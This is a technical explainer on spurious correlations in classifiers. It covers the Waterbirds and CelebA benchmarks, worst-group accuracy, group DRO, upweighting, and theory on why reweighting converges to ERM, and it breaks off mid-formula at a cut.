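# Training against spurious attributes: group DRO, balanced subsets, Just Train Twice and product-of-experts debiasing

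## Spurious attributes, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious attribute is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The property that does determine the label is the core feature. For a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, the core feature is the bird and the background is a spurious attribute. Most photographs of ducks and gulls show them on water, so the background predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does. A classifier can therefore score well on such photographs by using the background, but then fail on a gull in front of a forest.

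Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate communities write about this problem as "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" or the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals) and seldom cite one another. Their examples include an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner and a pneumonia detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the state of the lungs.

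The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset, which includes species names and a pixel-level outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Pasting the birds let the team set the correlation between bird type and background exactly. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The training set has 4,795 images, and *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists another 1,199 for validation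 and 5,794 for testing.

### Why standard training uses the background

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the *n* training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and ℓ is a loss that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. Every example has the same weight, 1/*n*. On Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly.

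The background rule is therefore a good one by ERM's measure, but it is less obvious why a network would learn it. The bird is in every picture and its species always determines the label, so a network that relied on the bird could classify all 4,795 pictures correctly. One older explanation assumes that the core feature is unreliable, so the spurious attribute adds information. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, objected that this cannot account for tasks like Waterbirds. They proved that linear classifiers can learn to use the spurious attribute even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, and traced the effect to two properties of the training data.

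They call one of these geometric skew. Given enough time on data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which is the separator with the smallest weights that still classifies every example with a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed, on handwritten digits and on small photographs, that the weights this takes grow with the number of examples. Write $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ for the size of the weights needed to separate the whole training set by the core feature alone, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ for the size needed to separate only the examples that break the correlation. There are few of those, so $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is much smaller. A classifier that sorts the majority by background needs core-feature weights only for the exceptions, and its total weights come out smaller than those of a classifier that uses the core feature throughout.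 With the background coded as +1 or −1, the weight on it satisfies

$$w_{\text{sp}} \geq 1 - 2\sqrt{\|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

As the exceptions become rarer, the ratio falls towards zero and the bound rises towards 1. Swapping the background then takes about 2 off a margin of about 1, which flips the prediction. The argument relies on the observed growth of the weights. The paper suggests, without proving it, that the weights grow because larger samples contain harder examples.

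The other property, statistical skew, matters because training time is finite. Early in training all examples have about the same loss, so each update roughly follows the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. If the background has strength *B* and matches the label with probability *p*, that average pushes the background weight by (2*p* − 1)*B*, which at Waterbirds' 95% is 0.9*B*. Later gradients are much smaller, and the background's share of the output fades only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. One experiment isolated this effect by starting with equal numbers of matching and mismatching images and duplicating the matching ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new points, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the enlarged set still relied more on the spurious attribute. The same reasoning suggests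 that repeating the mismatching images can offset the statistical skew but leaves the geometric skew in place.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give a related explanation based on memorisation. A network with far more parameters than it needs can fit any awkward training image through details peculiar to that image, which don't help it classify others. They argue that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A network that sorts Waterbirds by background has to memorise 240 exceptions, while one that sorts by a noisy core feature has to memorise every image in the dataset where that feature misleads it. In simulations with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, a small model reached 28.5% error on its worst group, while large models levelled off at around 55% despite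 doing better on average. When the spurious feature was replaced with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. This explanation assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, an assumption that Nagarajan and colleagues do not need.

Neither account depends on one feature being easier to learn than the other, though water is presumably an easier pattern than the shape of a bird. Recent theory takes this up. For a simplified model of early training, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature whenever

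$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

where $\beta^{s}$ and $\beta^{c}$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α reflects how frequently the spurious one accompanies the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) makes the core feature harder still: the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, so neither input gives it away alone, while the spurious feature is linear. In a two-layer network under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the model on small random batches, the spurious feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it. The choice of optimiser has some influence as well. On synthetic data in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a network relied heavily on the simple spurious feature under SGD, and less so under Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

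These results come from toy models, but a real network trained on Waterbirds behaves similarly. After one pass through the training data, an ERM model in the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues had 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group. A rule that used only the background would have 95% and 0%.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To put a number on this failure, researchers divide the data into groups. A group is the set of all examples that share one value *a* of the spurious attribute and one label *y*, so two backgrounds and two kinds of bird make four groups. An annotation that records which group an example belongs to is a group label. Small groups in which the correlation does not hold are minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst:

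$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \in g\right], \qquad g = (a, y)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for input *x*. Many papers report worst-group error instead, which is 1 minus this figure.

*ExMap* (2024) gives the training sizes of the four Waterbirds groups, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives an ERM model's test accuracy on each group.

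| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds needs some care. The test set does not have the training set's mixture: half of the landbirds in it are on water and half of the waterbirds on land, because otherwise there would be too few of the rare combinations to measure anything. (The validation set has the same even split, which matters for tuning.) Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the accuracy on each group and average the four figures with the groups' *training* shares as weights:

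$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group *g*. For the figures in the table this is 0.730 × 99.3 + 0.220 × 96.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6, or 97.3%, the average that Liu and colleagues report. A plain count of correct answers on the test set would give somewhere between 84% and 87%. The published average thus describes how the model would do if new photographs had the same mixture as the training set.

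The gap can be wider than in the table. In the 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, with ordinary settings until it fitted the training data, and measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. If that group is waterbirds on land, it has 1.2% of the weight and contributes about 0.7 points to the average (0.012 × 60.0). The other groups contribute the remaining 96.6 points with a combined accuracy of 97.7%. Raising the worst group's accuracy to 100% would add less than half a point to the average. If every waterbird on land were misclassified, the average would still be 96.6%.

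The two ERM models have the same average accuracy to one decimal place but differ by more than 12 points on the worst group. Liu and colleagues chose their settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A method's gain over ERM therefore depends on how carefully someone tuned the ERM baseline.

### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

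Three further datasets recur in the experiments. Unlike Waterbirds, none of them has a correlation that the researchers set by hand.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Only about 6% of the blond people are men, so "male" is strong evidence against "blond". Women with other hair colours are far more numerous than blond men, and the ERM model of Liu and colleagues classified 95.1% of these women correctly, compared with 47.2% of the blond men. Its average accuracy was 95.6%.

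Each example in the text dataset MultiNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Crowdworkers often used negation when writing contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues defined the spurious attribute as the presence of *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing* in the hypothesis, so a hypothesis that negates only with "not" counts as having no negation. Three labels and two values of the attribute give six groups. The smallest group, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Sagawa and colleagues made their own split of the data, with half for training, because the official test set is accessible only through a leaderboard that does not break results down by group.

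On MultiNLI, ERM had its lowest accuracy, 67.9%, on neutral pairs with negation, according to Liu and colleagues. It reached 80.4% on entailment with negation, even though that group is the smallest. Negation still had a clear effect on accuracy, which was 94.5% on contradictions with a negation word and 77.0% on those without one.

CivilComments-WILDS contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is the mention of one of eight demographic identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, which is a problem for methods that must assign each example to exactly one group.

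This dataset shows the expected pattern of errors less clearly than the others. A model that treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity should err mostly on non-toxic comments that mention one. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues was right on 92.6% of comments overall, but it did worst on *toxic* comments that mention Christians, at 57.4%, and got 96.3% of the non-toxic ones right. Its accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention Black people was only 74.6%, which partly fits the expected pattern. But the errors depend more on the label than on whether a comment mentions an identity, so a higher worst-group accuracy here is weaker evidence that a method has dealt with the spurious attribute.

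### Identifying the exceptions and balancing them out

Methods for raising worst-group accuracy differ in how they identify the training examples that break the spurious correlation, and in how they then change training.

An annotator can record the spurious attribute of every training example, which yields group labels directly. This is expensive, and someone has to know beforehand which attribute to look for. For CivilComments, annotators have to note every identity that each comment mentions. Delzer and Bender found that the need for group labels hindered the practical use of many methods. A cheaper option is to use the errors of a first model. If a briefly trained ERM model relies mainly on the background, the images it gets wrong will include many of those whose background is unusual for their class. The third option is a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the spurious attribute,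 either by design or because it is too weak to learn much else. Its probabilities indicate how strongly the attribute alone predicts each example's label.

Balancing can change the weights of the examples, the data or the loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses group labels to put more weight on whichever group currently has a high loss, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average. Progressive data expansion (PDE) also uses group labels, but it changes the data. It starts training on a subset with equal numbers from each group, then adds the remaining examples in small steps. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for the training set. It trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Product-of-experts debiasing (PoE) changes the loss by multiplying the main model's class probabilities by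 those of a bias-only model during training and renormalising the result.

Identifying the groups well does not guarantee that balancing them will work. The ResNet50 that scored 60.0% on its worst test group had already classified every training image correctly. Its loss on the 56 waterbirds on land was close to zero, so multiplying that loss by a large weight changes very little.

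## Group DRO: minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO replaces ERM's average loss with a maximum, the loss of the worst group, so that a model can no longer fail on waterbirds on land at almost no cost. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which prepares a model for test data that follow a different distribution from the training data. The designer first specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, containing the distributions that the test data might follow, and then looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them:

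$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\left[\ell(x, y; \theta)\right]$$

The result depends heavily on what $\mathcal{Q}$ contains. Many DRO methods, including CVaR DRO, which needs no group labels, admit every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues objected that such a set can include implausible distributions, and that guarding against them makes a model overly pessimistic. They built the set from groups instead. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group *g*, and let *q* be a list of *m* non-negative weights, one per group, that sum to 1. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups:

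$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \geq 0, \; \sum_{g} q_g = 1 \right\}$$

On Waterbirds, such a mixture can make waterbirds on land common or rare, but it doesn't change the photographs within that group. Hu and colleagues had already used group mixtures for shifts in label frequencies, and Oren and colleagues had used them for shifts between data sources.

This choice makes the worst case easy to find. Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 on the four groups. Its loss on a mixture is the average of these numbers with *q* as the weights, so an even mixture gives 0.675. No weighted average can exceed its largest term, and the mixture that consists entirely of the third group reaches 1.5. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group (or a tie between several), and the search over infinitely many distributions becomes a comparison of *m* numbers:

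$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Each group's loss is an average over its own $n_g$ examples, so a larger group gets no extra weight in the objective. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, they alone determine the objective, and the 3,498 landbirds on land have no influence on it until their own average loss is the highest. Training needs a group label for every example, but the trained model can make predictions without one because the group is never an input.

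### The online algorithm

One way to minimise a maximum is to find the worst group at every step and train only on that. Oren and colleagues had used an algorithm of this kind, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group and changes the weights gradually. At each step it picks a group *g* at random, with equal probability for every group, and draws one example (*x*, *y*) from it. It then raises that group's weight according to the loss on the example and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1:

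$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\left(\eta_q \, \ell(x, y; \theta)\right), \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}$$

Finally it takes an ordinary gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x, y; \theta)$$

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. The update of *q* is an exponentiated gradient step. The gradient of the weighted loss with respect to $q_g$ is the loss of group *g*, and the algorithm multiplies the weight by the exponential of this gradient instead of adding the gradient, which keeps every weight positive. The update of *q* increases the weighted loss by shifting weight towards the groups with high losses, while the update of θ reduces those losses.

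Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update for all groups at once, which makes it easier to follow by hand. As an example, we assign the four losses above to the Waterbirds groups and start with equal weights of 0.25 and a step size $\eta_q$ of 0.5.

| Group | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | 0.25 × exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
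|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.051 | 0.263 | 0.18 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 1.492 | 0.373 | 0.26 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 2.117 | 0.529 | 0.36 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 1.162 | 0.290 | 0.20 |

Dividing the fourth column by its sum, 1.455, gives the new weights. Waterbirds on land now have 36% of the weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM. This weight is spread over 56 images, so each counts about 126 times as much as an image of a landbird on land. If the losses stayed the same, ten such updates would put about 97% of the weight on this group. In practice, the model improves on the group, its loss falls, and another group may become the worst. The version that draws one group at a time changes the weights less evenly. If it drew a waterbird on land first, that group's weight would rise to 0.41 and the other three would fall to 0.20 each.

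Most of the computing time goes into the loss and its gradient, which ERM needs as well, so the algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary SGD for the same number of passes through the data.

Sagawa and colleagues also proved how quickly the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the remaining gap after *T* steps, measured for the average of all the parameter values that the algorithm has visited. Then

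$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \leq 2m \sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}}$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. It also grows slightly faster than the number of groups. The proof requires a convex loss, which means that a straight line between two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface, and every local minimum is a global one. This holds for logistic regression but not for a neural network. For the networks in the experiments, the evidence that the algorithm works is empirical.

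### Fixed weights and the two-point counterexample

Group DRO would not need to change the weights during training if we could choose good ones beforehand. Importance weighting fixes each group's weight before training and minimises the weighted average of the losses. The weight is usually the inverse of the group's size, which makes all groups count equally.

If the losses are convex, and the allowed parameters and distributions form bounded, closed and convex sets, then there are fixed group weights *q*\* for which a group DRO solution θ\* is also one of the solutions of ordinary weighted training. The model θ\* minimises the average loss under *q*\*, and *q*\* is the mixture of groups on which θ\* has the highest loss. But finding *q*\* requires solving the group DRO problem first, so the equivalence saves no work, and weighting groups by inverse size is only a guess at *q*\*.

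Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with a dataset of two equally likely points and a model with a single parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution θ\* has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but any fixed weighting leads to one of two other solutions, θ₁ or θ₂, which both have a worst-case loss of 1.0. To see how this can happen, suppose that both points have a loss of 0.6 at θ\*, while at θ₁ the first point has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1.0, and at θ₂ the two losses are swapped. The weighted average at θ\* is 0.6 whatever the weights are. If the first point has at least half of the weight, the average at θ₁ is at most 0.5, which is lower than at θ\*. If the second point has more than half, the same is true of θ₂. Minimising the weighted average therefore never gives θ\*, because a very low loss on one point can offset a high loss on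 the other.

Real datasets may not resemble this example, so the team also compared the methods on images. To train the upweighted model, they sampled every group with equal probability, so each waterbird on land counted about 62 times as much as a landbird on land throughout training. They tuned the regularisation and stopping point of every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Test accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
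|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

Upweighting alone achieves 24 of the 28 points that group DRO gains over ERM on Waterbirds, and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. Group DRO's additional gain is modest and uncertain. On CelebA, the standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.3 points imply that the worst group has about 180 test images, so group DRO's 5.6-point advantage over upweighting is a difference of about ten images. The case for adjusting the weights during training is stronger on the text dataset MultiNLI, where upweighting did worse than ERM and group DRO did much better.

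Group DRO's lower average on Waterbirds fits a more general result in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which proves that an ERM model can face a trade-off between its reliance on a spurious correlation and its test loss. Some reliance can therefore improve performance on data that resemble the training set.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Both methods in the table depended on careful regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CelebA with standard settings until it fitted the training set, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

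This is because such a network has a training loss close to zero on every group. The maximum is therefore close to zero too, and an ERM model already comes close to minimising the group DRO objective. The group weights also stop changing, because the factor $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$ is near 1. Only a generalisation gap remains, the difference between a group's performance in training and on new images. Group DRO minimises the worst *training* loss and has no direct control over this gap.

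The team tried two ways to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The first was a stronger L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. The usual $\lambda$ for a ResNet50 is 0.0001, which still allows a perfect fit, so they raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, which ends training before the network can memorise the exceptions. They stopped after one pass through the data, whereas standard training used 300 passes on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA.

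| Dataset and training | ERM average | Group DRO average | ERM worst group | Group DRO worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
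| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone lowers ERM's accuracy on the worst group, by a large margin on Waterbirds. A regularised network cannot fit every training image, and ERM sacrifices those that contribute least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Because the penalty also narrowed the generalisation gap, most of group DRO's accuracy carried over to the test set.

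The Waterbirds result under standard training fits this explanation less well. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% and ERM 60.0%, although both had fitted the training set perfectly. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly under standard training, which is true on CelebA but hard to reconcile with a 17-point difference on Waterbirds. Two networks with near-zero training loss can still classify new images differently, and the group weights early in training may influence which solution a network reaches.

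### Adjusting for group size

Even a strong penalty does not narrow the gap equally for all groups. In the regularised group DRO model for Waterbirds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Equal training losses would therefore still leave waterbirds on land behind on new photographs. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

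$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \left\{ \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The form $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ comes from statistical bounds on how far a training average can differ from the true value, and *C* is a constant that the user tunes. With *C* = 2, the value that worked best on the Waterbirds validation set, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the larger group's. The term does not depend on θ, so its gradient is zero and it affects the model only by changing which group counts as the worst. In ERM, it would only add a constant to the loss, which would not affect the model.

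On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less between groups, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting *C* too high overcompensates. At *C* = 4, waterbirds on land improved at the expense of landbirds on land.

The adjustment may also account for much of group DRO's advantage over upweighting on Waterbirds. Group DRO's 91.4% came from a search that included the adjustment. Without it, group DRO reached 84.6% with a strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping, both below upweighting's 88.0%, though the comparison is not quite fair because those two models had less tuning. Tuning *C* also requires enough validation images from the smallest group. The team expected that a validation set as skewed as the training set would make tuning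 harder and noisier.

### Larger networks and memorised exceptions

If weak regularisation undoes the benefit of group weights, a larger network might do the same, since it too can fit more of the training set. In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes with upweighting, which is simpler to analyse than group DRO. On CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet10. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% on the test set. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though the average test error fell. On Waterbirds they used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. A model with 90 combinations had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit the training set had a worst-group error below 42.4%.

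To prove that a preference for memorising few examples can cause this, they analysed a linear classifier whose inputs contain one core feature, one spurious feature and *N* features of pure noise. When *N* is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights can therefore correct the prediction for that example while hardly affecting any other. Each example memorised in this way makes the weight vector longer.

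Because gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, the separator with the shortest weight vector wins. The length depends on how many examples a classifier memorises: the $n_{\text{min}}$ minority examples if it uses only the spurious feature, and a constant fraction of all *n* examples if it uses only the noisy core feature. With $\sigma^2$ as the variance of the noise features and constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, the team proved that

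$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \leq \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2 \, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \geq \frac{\gamma_3 \, n}{\sigma^2}$$

where the first bound holds for at least one separator that ignores the core feature, and the second for every separator that ignores the spurious one. When minority examples are rare enough, the spurious solution is shorter. Under the theorem's conditions, a sufficiently large model is wrong on at least two thirds of its worst group, which is worse than guessing. A model without the noise features, trained with the same upweighting, can stay below one quarter.

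The theorem's conditions are extreme. At most one example in 2,001 may break the correlation, and at least 100 must do so, so the theorem applies only to datasets with more than 200,000 examples. On Waterbirds, one image in 20 breaks the correlation. In the team's simulations, the effect also appeared with 10% minority examples, which suggests that it extends well beyond the theorem. When the groups were equal in size, the effect disappeared and large models had the lowest worst-group error.

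### When reweighting leads back to ERM

Upweighting did not prevent any of this, although it gave the minority groups as much total weight as the majority. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why with a simple case in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 5 is the same as including it five times, and duplicating points does not move the max-margin classifier. Byrd and Lipton had found in experiments that importance weights have little effect on large networks unless the networks are regularised. Xu, Ye and Ruan then proved that, for linear classifiers, training with any fixed positive weights converges to the same max-margin solution as ERM.

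Group DRO changes its weights during training, so a proof for fixed weights does not cover it. Zhai and colleagues extended the proof to generalised reweighting, their term for any method that minimises a weighted average of the training losses, with weights that may change at every step. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to θ. The weights determine how much of each input is added, but θ can only move in the directions that the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable θ fits all the labels, so any method whose training loss goes to zero must converge to it, whatever weights it used.

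In an experiment with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. With squared loss, the difference between a reweighted model and an ERM model shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, provided that each example's weight converges to a positive value. A small L2 penalty doesn't help, because if the training loss still falls below some level ε, the regularised model differs from the unregularised ERM model by at most an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the digit experiment, the three methods still reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 separated them, but it also kept the training loss from reaching zero. This agrees with the results on Waterbirds and CelebA, where group DRO needed a penalty at least a thousand times the usual one.

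These theorems assume that training continues indefinitely and, for neural networks, that the network is so wide that its features barely change during training. For classification without a penalty, the proof covers only linear models. A pretrained ResNet50 satisfies none of these assumptions exactly, and the 17-point difference on Waterbirds under standard training shows that it need not behave as the theorems predict. The theory also does not cover early stopping. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but point to broader benchmarks where reweighting methods did not clearly beat ERM even with it.

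Wang and colleagues dispute that the size of the model is to blame at all. They attribute the problem to the shape of the usual loss functions. Once a linear classifier is right on every training example, gradient descent keeps lowering the loss by making the weight vector longer. Let *s* be its length, and let $m_i$ be the margin of example *i* for a weight vector of length 1. With the logistic loss, the contribution of an example with weight $w_i$ is approximately

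$$w_i \, e^{-s m_i} = e^{-(s m_i - \ln w_i)}$$

The weight only subtracts a constant from an exponent that keeps growing. A weight of 20 subtracts about 3, which matters when $s m_i$ is 5 and is negligible when it is 500. If the loss instead falls off as a power of the margin, the contribution is $w_i/(s m_i)^{\alpha}$. The factor $s^{-\alpha}$ is then common to all examples, so their relative weights stay in force however long training continues. For such polynomially tailed losses, they proved that the direction of a linear classifier converges to

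$$\hat{\theta}_{\alpha} = \arg\min_{\|\theta\| = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{(y_i \, x_i \cdot \theta)^{\alpha}}$$

with a positive margin on every example. This solution depends on the weights and gives larger margins to examples with larger ones.

The weights that work best here are much larger than the usual ones. For one rare and one common class, Wang and colleagues proved that with α = 1 the test error goes to zero as the dataset grows if the rare class has a weight of about τ³, where τ is the ratio of common to rare examples. At a ratio of ten to one, that weight is about 1,000, whereas standard importance weighting would use 10. The max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 in the same setting. The theorem concerns rare classes rather than spurious attributes, but they also trained neural networks on CelebA and on an imbalanced set of small photographs. Their loss consistently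 did better than weighted cross-entropy, by up to 9 points of test accuracy.

Another remedy is to change the margins directly. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) introduces a loss that combines additive and multiplicative corrections to the model's raw class scores. For linear models, the multiplicative corrections provably produce larger margins for minority classes, and a version of the loss applies the same idea to groups. Zhai and colleagues note that additive corrections affect the course of training but not its end point. According to Wang and colleagues, the work on multiplicative corrections offers no guidance on how to choose them.

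Practitioners need not prefer small networks because of these results. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) finds that under plain ERM, larger models have a similar or lower worst-group error in almost all settings, and that larger pretrained models do better on the worst group of Waterbirds. This is compatible with the harm from size that Sagawa and colleagues measured, which appears when small models benefit from upweighting and large ones do not. Under ERM, the small models in their experiments also had a poor worst-group error, so they had no such advantage over large ones. Where group labels are available, group DRO still generally has a lower worst-group error than ERM in the model-size study.

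### Imperfect groups and shifts within groups

The intended guarantee of group DRO covers only mixtures of the groups someone has defined. Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on CelebA with wrongly defined groups. They withheld the gender attribute and supplied a related one, "wearing lipstick", along with four attributes that had no special connection to hair colour: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. The five binary attributes and two labels made 64 groups. With a strong L2 penalty, the model reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

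Group DRO thus kept most of its advantage, but the test was fairly mild because lipstick is a close substitute for the true attribute and all five attributes came from the dataset's existing annotations. A user without annotations must infer the groups, which is harder. Delzer and Bender ran group DRO with true group labels and again with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. They found that the tool worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups, which is when a user would most need it.

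Correct groups can still mislead if their contents change. The 56 waterbirds on land are a small sample of all the waterbirds that might appear on land, and no mixture of the four groups contains a species that is missing from the sample. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, widen the uncertainty set (which they call an ambiguity set) to allow for this. Each group's distribution $P_g$ may shift to a nearby distribution $Q_g$ before the groups mix:

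$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g Q_g \;:\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \leq \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}} \;\text{ for all } g \right\}$$

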